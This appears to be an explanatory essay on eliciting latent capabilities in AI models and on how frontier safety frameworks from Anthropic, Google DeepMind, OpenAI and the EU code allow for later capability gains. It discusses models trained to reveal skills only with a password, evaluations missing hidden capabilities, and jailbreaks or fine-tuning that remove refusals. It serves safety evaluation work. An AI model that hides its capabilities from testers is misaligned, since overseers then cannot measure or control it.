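*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) classifies a capability as latent if prompting or steering (changing the model's activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This rule is easy to apply, but it can misclassify a capability that somebody has hidden. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show a capability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. They found that fine-tuning worked best, examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and steering was not effective. An evaluator who relied on steering would have wrongly called these capabilities absent.

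The verdict on a model's capability can change considerably depending on how much help the evaluator allows. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator repeatedly tests one model on 100 security puzzles, allowing a little more help each time.

| What the evaluator allows | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one attempt per puzzle | 0 |
| One prompt, 1,000 attempts per puzzle | 4 |
| The same, with a code interpreter | 30 |
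| The same, after training on 100 examples | 70 |

All four results are correct, and none is the model's "real" score. An evaluator who claims that a model lacks a capability should therefore state the elicitation budget, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and training allowed. "The model cannot do this" would become "no success in 10,000 attempts, with five prompts, a code interpreter, 50,000 tokens per attempt and no fine-tuning". A reader can compare that budget with the resources a likely attacker would have.

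Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, express the budget as a single number. They consider every program that could use a model to do a task, and define the complexity of the task as the length of the shortest one that scores well enough:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

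Here T is the task, δ is the required score, θ is the model's weights and P is the program. Any prompt, training data or new weights that the program contains count towards its length, but standard software libraries do not. A model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to a task if a program of at most b bits reaches score δ. Prompts and fine-tuning can therefore be compared by program length.

The team tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following on three open models. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Models that had only been pre-trained often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best performance. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

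These results suggest that latent and absent capabilities differ in degree. At 16 bits per weight, a 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 gigabytes, so a capability that needs a 1-gigabyte program is latent only in a very loose sense. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled threshold between the two and chose not to set one.

A useful budget also has to include running time and the work of finding the program, not just the program's length in bits. A program that keeps sampling until the checker accepts can be very short even if it would run for a thousand years, and a one-line prompt is short even if it took months to discover.

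### A hundred training examples

Suppose a model scores no better than guessing on a set of four-option questions, then scores 90% after training on 100 examples. The training may have brought out a skill the model already had, or it may have taught the model a new one.

Counting bits gives a partial answer. Each correct answer is one of four letters and carries at most 2 bits, so 100 answers carry at most 200 bits, or 25 bytes. That is far too little to teach chemistry, so if the questions are about chemistry, the model must already have known most of what it needed. But 25 bytes is enough to teach a short new rule, or a shortcut such as choosing the longest option. If the examples are worked solutions, they can carry thousands of bits, and the argument is much weaker.

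Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information a model takes from its training examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \; - \; n\,L_{\text{final}}$$

EDL stands for excess description length, and n is the number of examples. ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on answer i, in bits, just before it trains on that answer. L_final is the trained model's average error on new questions. EDL is large when the model starts with big errors, keeps making them for many examples, and ends with small ones.

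Two hypothetical models both start by guessing, with an error of 2 bits per answer. Model X needs three examples to identify the task, and its error is 0.2 bits from then on. Model Y stays at 2 bits for 60 examples, falls to 1 bit for the next 40, and reaches 0.2 bits after that. With ten examples, Y is still guessing, but with 100 examples and several further passes through them, both models reach 0.2 bits on new questions.

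| Training examples | Model X, total EDL | Model X, per example | Model Y, total EDL | Model Y, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 bits | 0.54 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 100 | 5.4 bits | 0.054 | 140 bits | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 bits | 0.0054 | 140 bits | 0.14 |

On 100 examples the two models reach the same final score, but Y takes in about 26 times as much information. Donoway and colleagues argue that EDL per example falls steadily when training brings out an existing skill, as in X, and rises at first when training teaches a new one, as in Y. They report seeing both patterns in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When they taught a model multiplication in another notation beforehand, a task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the model needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn it. This is good evidence that the measure tracks prior skill,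 because the researchers changed the prior skill directly.

Other work also finds that revealing a skill can take very little information. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close as much as half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes.

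Evaluators can also elicit capabilities without human-labelled answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this and reports results that match or exceed training on human labels for a variety of tasks. When a score rises this way, human labels cannot have supplied the missing knowledge, so the model probably had it already.

None of these methods can distinguish latent from absent capabilities in every case. If the 100 examples show a model how to combine two skills it already has, the EDL could fall anywhere between those of X and Y. The result also depends on the training algorithm, so an inefficient algorithm could make a latent skill look like a new one. Donoway and colleagues' analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. EDL is also calculated from a completed training run, so it is more useful for explaining a jump than for predicting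 one.

The distinction still matters for safety. If the skill was latent, someone without examples may be able to bring it out with a good prompt, but if the examples taught it, keeping such examples out of circulation offers some protection.

### What can hide a capability from a test

The simplest obstacle to detecting a capability is having too few samples. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success, from those it will practically never solve to those it solves reliably. In between are tasks a bigger test might show the model can solve. By the 3/n bound, detecting a one-in-a-million success rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 million attempts. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, the test costs $300,000.

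Splitting the task can make this much cheaper. Suppose the task has two stages, the model succeeds at each once in a thousand attempts, and the evaluator can supply a correct first stage. Then 3,000 attempts at each stage would probably produce at least one success at both, for at most $600.

Evaluators may also measure the wrong quantity, for example by scoring immediate answers from a model that needs to reason first. More benchmarks do not necessarily help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that statistical methods for extracting underlying abilities from many benchmark scores often recover something close to the model's size.

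Giving the model correct earlier work before scoring each step, as in the 20-step task, separates causes of failure that a total score combines. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also scores each step after giving the model wrong earlier work. Comparing that score with the model's usual score shows whether wrong earlier work misleads the model or still helps guide it.

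Sometimes progress is visible only in the weights, as with sparse parity. In principle, someone can then detect it, but only if they know what to look for.

Other capabilities depend on something the evaluator does not have. Step-by-step prompting needed only an idea, but a tool may not exist yet, and a person can do the tool's job in a test only after somebody has thought of the tool. Capabilities that depend on new training methods or datasets are even harder to detect, because these change the model itself.

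The result of a training run can also depend on chance. If the developer has not yet drawn the random seed, the current weights contain no information about it.

A capability can also be present but take too much testing to find. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, a network can have a property that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point to a separate limit, which is that no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest successful program in every case. Finding a working program shows that the shortest is no longer than that one, but failing to find one proves very little. Evaluators can therefore show that a given budget is enough to bring out a capability, but usually cannot prove that a smaller one would fail. This limit does not make any particular capability undetectable.

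### Why the weights alone cannot settle the outcome

A better test of the same model would overcome most of these obstacles. The exception is future training, which remains an obstacle however good the test is.

1. A measurement takes a model's weights and a test, and returns a result. The result depends only on those weights, the test and any random draws made during the test.
2. Two developers start with identical copies of a model. One uses training recipe A and the other uses recipe B. A recipe includes the data, the reward, the length of training and the seed.
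3. The copy trained with A passes a dangerous-capability test, and the copy trained with B fails it.
4. Before training the copies were identical, so every measurement would have given the same result for both, apart from chance.
5. A forecast based only on that result must also be the same for both copies. If it is a plain yes or no, it is wrong for one of them.

Outcomes have diverged like this in practice, depending on the choice of reward in DELTA and on the random seed in Bansal and colleagues' two runs from the same early checkpoint.

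Measuring the starting weights can still support a probability estimate. If 30% of the recipes a developer is equally likely to choose would produce the capability, the best yes-or-no forecast is "no", and it will be wrong 30% of the time, however thorough the tests. Measurements can also rank models by how close they seem to a capability. Pass@64 did this fairly well for two of the three models that Kang and colleagues studied.

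Tests of a model can bound what further training will achieve only if that training is limited. Without a limit, training could replace all the weights with those of a stronger model of the same design, so no test of the original model could rule anything out. A claim such as "this model will not learn the task" must therefore specify a training budget, just as a claim about the model's present abilities must specify an elicitation budget.

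Routes to a capability jump differ in whether they change the model's weights. A new prompt, a tool or a larger number of samples leaves the weights unchanged, so an evaluator could test the same model with it today if the tool exists and somebody thinks of trying it. Training produces different weights, which nobody can test until they exist.

Evaluators often know the training recipe, and the argument does not apply to a forecast that uses both the weights and the full recipe, because A and B then give the forecaster different information. If the recipe includes the seed, the weights and recipe together largely determine the outcome, apart from small variations in the hardware's arithmetic. But researchers do not know how to reliably predict that outcome without running the training.

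### Trial training and its limit

Evaluators can do some of that training themselves on a copy of the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to elicit dangerous capabilities: prompting a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse requests, and fine-tuning a model on the specific dangerous task. If fine-tuning produces the capability, the evaluator no longer has to predict whether training can produce it.

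Trial runs can also support forecasts for stronger models, as Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments did. Trial runs improve substantially on testing fixed weights and are the best available reply to the fixed-weights argument.

A trial tests only the recipes the evaluator chooses, so a failure may mean only that the data, reward or seed was wrong. A trial can also be too short, as one that ended during DELTA's long plateau would have been.

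Longer trials reduce this risk but give less warning. A trial as long as the developer's full training run would show what that recipe does, but by then the evaluator would have created the model whose capability the test was meant to predict. The evaluator still couldn't be certain what a method invented the following year would do.

### What each measurement can detect

The entries below assume that evaluators test a model before the jump, and that they know which task to test.

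| Route to the jump | Answer likelihood | Partial credit | Large-k sampling | Trial fine-tuning | Internal probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt learning in pre-training | Uncertain: the probability can stay near zero until just before the jump, though its logarithm might rise sooner | Often no: in sparse parity, a partly correct rule scores the same as guessing | Only if rare successes come before the jump | Sometimes: it can bring out a skill at a higher loss, but cannot show how the seed will affect later pre-training | Yes in small networks whose solution is known; unproven for specific skills in language models |
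| Step-by-step reasoning | No, if it scores only the immediate answer | Yes, if the model writes its steps and the evaluator grades them | Yes, if the model reasons before each answer | Usually: worked solutions can prompt the model to write out its steps | Limited: some intermediate results do not exist until the model writes them |
| Tools and scaffolds | No: it leaves out what the tool would return | Yes, if evaluators test each step with correct earlier work; a total score can stop at one blocked step | Yes for gains from retries; no for steps that are impossible without the tool | Limited: it can teach tool use but cannot supply a missing tool | Limited: the missing information is outside the weights |
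| Fine-tuning | Sometimes: a different question format can reveal hidden knowledge, but not what new examples will teach | Sometimes: it shows which parts the model can already do, but not whether it can learn the rest | Yes for rare latent skills; no for skills that the examples teach | Yes for similar data and methods; a failure does not rule out other recipes | Weak: a short trial run located the important weights better than inspecting the base model did |
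| Reinforcement learning | Weak: correct solutions had similar probabilities on problems that models later learned and on those they did not | Weak: in DELTA, it rose and then levelled off both on a task the model mastered and on one it never solved | Yes when successes are rare but detectable; no when the model fails every attempt | Partly: it can show that the skill is learnable, but reward, seed and length of training can change the result | Some promise: the direction of weight changes helped separate problems that models learned from those they did not |

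## How dangerous-capability tests allow for later gains

A developer usually tests a model for dangerous capabilities around the time of release, using the prompts, scaffold and training methods available then. People may use the model for a year or more afterward, and better methods can raise its scores without any new pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when the company changed two settings in the software around it. If those games had measured a dangerous capability and the limit had been 30%, the model would have passed the first test and failed the second.

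Many developers set such limits in a frontier safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and the protections the developer plans for each. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. To allow for later gains, a developer can keep a safety margin below the limit, re-test at intervals, test a version of the model that does not refuse, fine-tune the model before the test, or set a standard for how hard evaluators must try.

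### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed margin

The early frameworks used fixed numbers, usually measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. A developer that triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms increases its effective compute ninefold.

Under the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned to re-test after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months. It would use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed the tests and the danger threshold. The company also committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its first framework (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three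 months of progress in fine-tuning.

Anthropic dropped the buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024 and lengthened the interval to six months. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists where the company had fallen short of the old rules. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. The company judged that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, and leaving out chain-of-thought prompting can make a large difference: it would have hidden 30 points of text-davinci-002's ability on GSM8K.

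Anthropic also acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer. It considered this a minimal risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The buffer was therefore least reliable for sudden jumps, where it would have been most useful. Anthropic added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

### What the current frameworks require

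Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, has no fixed margin, compute multiple or elicitation budget. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

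These rules work best for jumps that arrive with a new model. A better scaffold for an old model does not trigger a separate analysis, so it could go unexamined until the next Risk Report. Anthropic must then report its evaluation results for each model, but the policy does not require it to rerun old tests with new methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its misalignment analysis.

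DeepMind later adopted an alert threshold, a test result that signals a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company can lower this threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. It also tries to test models with the scaffolding people are likely to build around them. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it applies protections before a model reaches the dangerous level. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, introduced a further set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in some domains. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

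OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, and combines cheap, frequent tests with rarer, more thorough ones. That is the right way to read a test result, but a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the model's true capability might be. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal requirements in California and the EU, and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

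In August 2026, while still developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber capabilities, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out is a cautious standard that in effect widens the safety margin as the evidence gets weaker. Anthropic had done something similar in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but published a report on sabotage risks anyway because the threshold was becoming harder to rule out.

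The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, has the most explicit elicitation standard of the four. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, and their effort must match both what potential misusers could do and how people will use the model. Examples of these methods include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation at answer time. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that, before release, signatories must also write a framework that sets out what will trigger an evaluation.

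### A sixfold margin and a tenfold gain

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor r between two tests, and new prompts, tools or fine-tuning methods add a compute-equivalent gain of g over the same period. A model just outside the margin at the first test can then get r × g times closer to the danger threshold before the second. A margin M is large enough only if

$$M \ge r \times g.$$

With Anthropic's original numbers, M was 6 and r could reach 4, which allowed for a g of only 1.5. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the methods they reviewed had a gain of more than 5.

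Once a developer has released a model and stopped training it, r is 1 and the whole margin is available for later methods. Even then, a sixfold margin can be too small. The LATS scaffold lifted GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on HumanEval, a gain equivalent to more than ten times the training compute. If, for illustration, the danger threshold were GPT-4's score with a simple prompt, testers using a simple prompt would have placed GPT-3.5 about ten times below it, safely outside a sixfold margin. LATS, published after GPT-3.5's release, would then have taken the model past the threshold without any new training.

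This example makes the margin look somewhat worse than it is. The tenfold figure is only an estimate, and not every attacker could afford the extra computation that LATS uses per answer. Also, if the testers had used a good scaffold from the start, the margin would have had to cover only the further improvement from LATS.

Wider margins can allow for larger gains. With r at 4, a gain of 5 requires a margin of 20, and a gain of 20 requires a margin of 80. An 80-fold margin is almost two steps the size of the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it would restrict many models that turn out to be harmless. No margin measured in compute can cover a task that is impossible without a certain tool.

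### What re-testing can catch

Re-testing covers any method that evaluators know about by the next test, including scaffolds and training recipes that did not exist at the first one, but it misses gains made between tests. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and in April announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at writing exploits. A re-test scheduled for three months after the February release would have come after the announcement, but a rule to test every new model would have caught the change.

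Combining re-testing with trial fine-tuning can sometimes warn of a capability before it appears. Snell and colleagues' forecasts worked at best from models trained with 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. A developer gets the warning only if it runs a test within that window. If the capability is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale of compute, the chance of this is log(lead) / log(testing interval), up to a maximum of 100%, where the lead and the interval are both ratios of compute.

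| Task | Lead in compute | Test every fourfold increase | Test every twofold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3x | 100% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 3.9x | 98% | 100% |
| CoLA | 2.3x | 60% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9x | 46% | 93% |

More frequent testing clearly helps here, but the table assumes that every forecast made within the window is correct, and some of Snell and colleagues' forecasts were badly wrong. Testing more often also takes staff time. Anthropic lengthened its interval because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods.

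### Removing refusals, fine-tuning and elicitation standards

Testing a version of the model without refusals shows what someone could get from it by using a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats refusals) or by training the refusals away, so the test covers jumps from either source. Removing refusals doesn't add skills, tools or reasoning time, so a score of zero still applies only to the setup tested.

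Fine-tuning the model before the test covers more, including latent skills, skills the developer has trained it to hide, and new skills that a modest number of examples can teach. It does not cover tasks that evaluators lack suitable examples for, and evaluators can learn little from a short run about what longer reinforcement learning could add, as DELTA's long plateau showed.

Elicitation standards cover the methods that attackers already have. The EU code's requirement that elicitation match that of potential misusers is sensible, because it ties the test to a real threat rather than a fixed budget. However, "state-of-the-art" refers to the methods available at the time of the test, so the standard doesn't cover a scaffold invented six months later.

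Under such a broad standard, testers can also put very different amounts of effort into a test. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of company practice includes flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model fails a task five times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

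### Whether margins and re-testing are enough

The best argument for relying on margins and frequent re-testing is that a developer only needs to know roughly how much new methods could add before the next test, not what those methods will be. Past gains give some idea of this amount. Strong models have gained little on coding tasks from swapping one working scaffold for another, so a developer that already tests with good tools may need only a modest margin. If a re-test finds a problem, a company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access.

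Developers can also act on a forecast instead of waiting for a released model to pass a test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. But this threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, which is probably easier to extrapolate than a single skill such as writing exploits.

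Delaying a model's use can also provide a margin. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. The wait is meant to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, but it also gives evaluators time to try more prompts, scaffolds and short training runs. Outside users still have far longer than two weeks to find better methods after release.

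The opposing argument is that past gains can't justify a margin for an unknown method. Suppose 20 methods have appeared and none gained more than the margin allows. Even if the next method came from the same distribution, its chance of exceeding the margin could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. A new method might also come from a different distribution. Chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning on long reasoning both had effects that earlier prompt improvements gave little reason to expect. Testing the current model more thoroughly doesn't solve this, because two copies of the same weights can end up with different capabilities if they are then trained differently.

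Anthropic partly accepts this argument. When it dropped the sixfold buffer, it said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays a critic's concern that the company may not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause. Less depends on such measurements under the current policy, which commits Anthropic to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead. This makes a wrong test result less likely to cause an unnecessary pause, but it also means that a correct warning may not lead to a pause.

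Safety margins can be useful because many gains come from known methods that attackers copy and improve gradually, although no margin can be shown to be safe for every future method. For unknown methods, responding quickly matters more than having a large margin. A developer could re-test its existing models whenever a new technique produces an unusually large gain on harmless benchmarks, instead of waiting for the next scheduled report. This would work only while the developer still controls access, because once it has published the weights, it can use the results to warn others but cannot withdraw the model.
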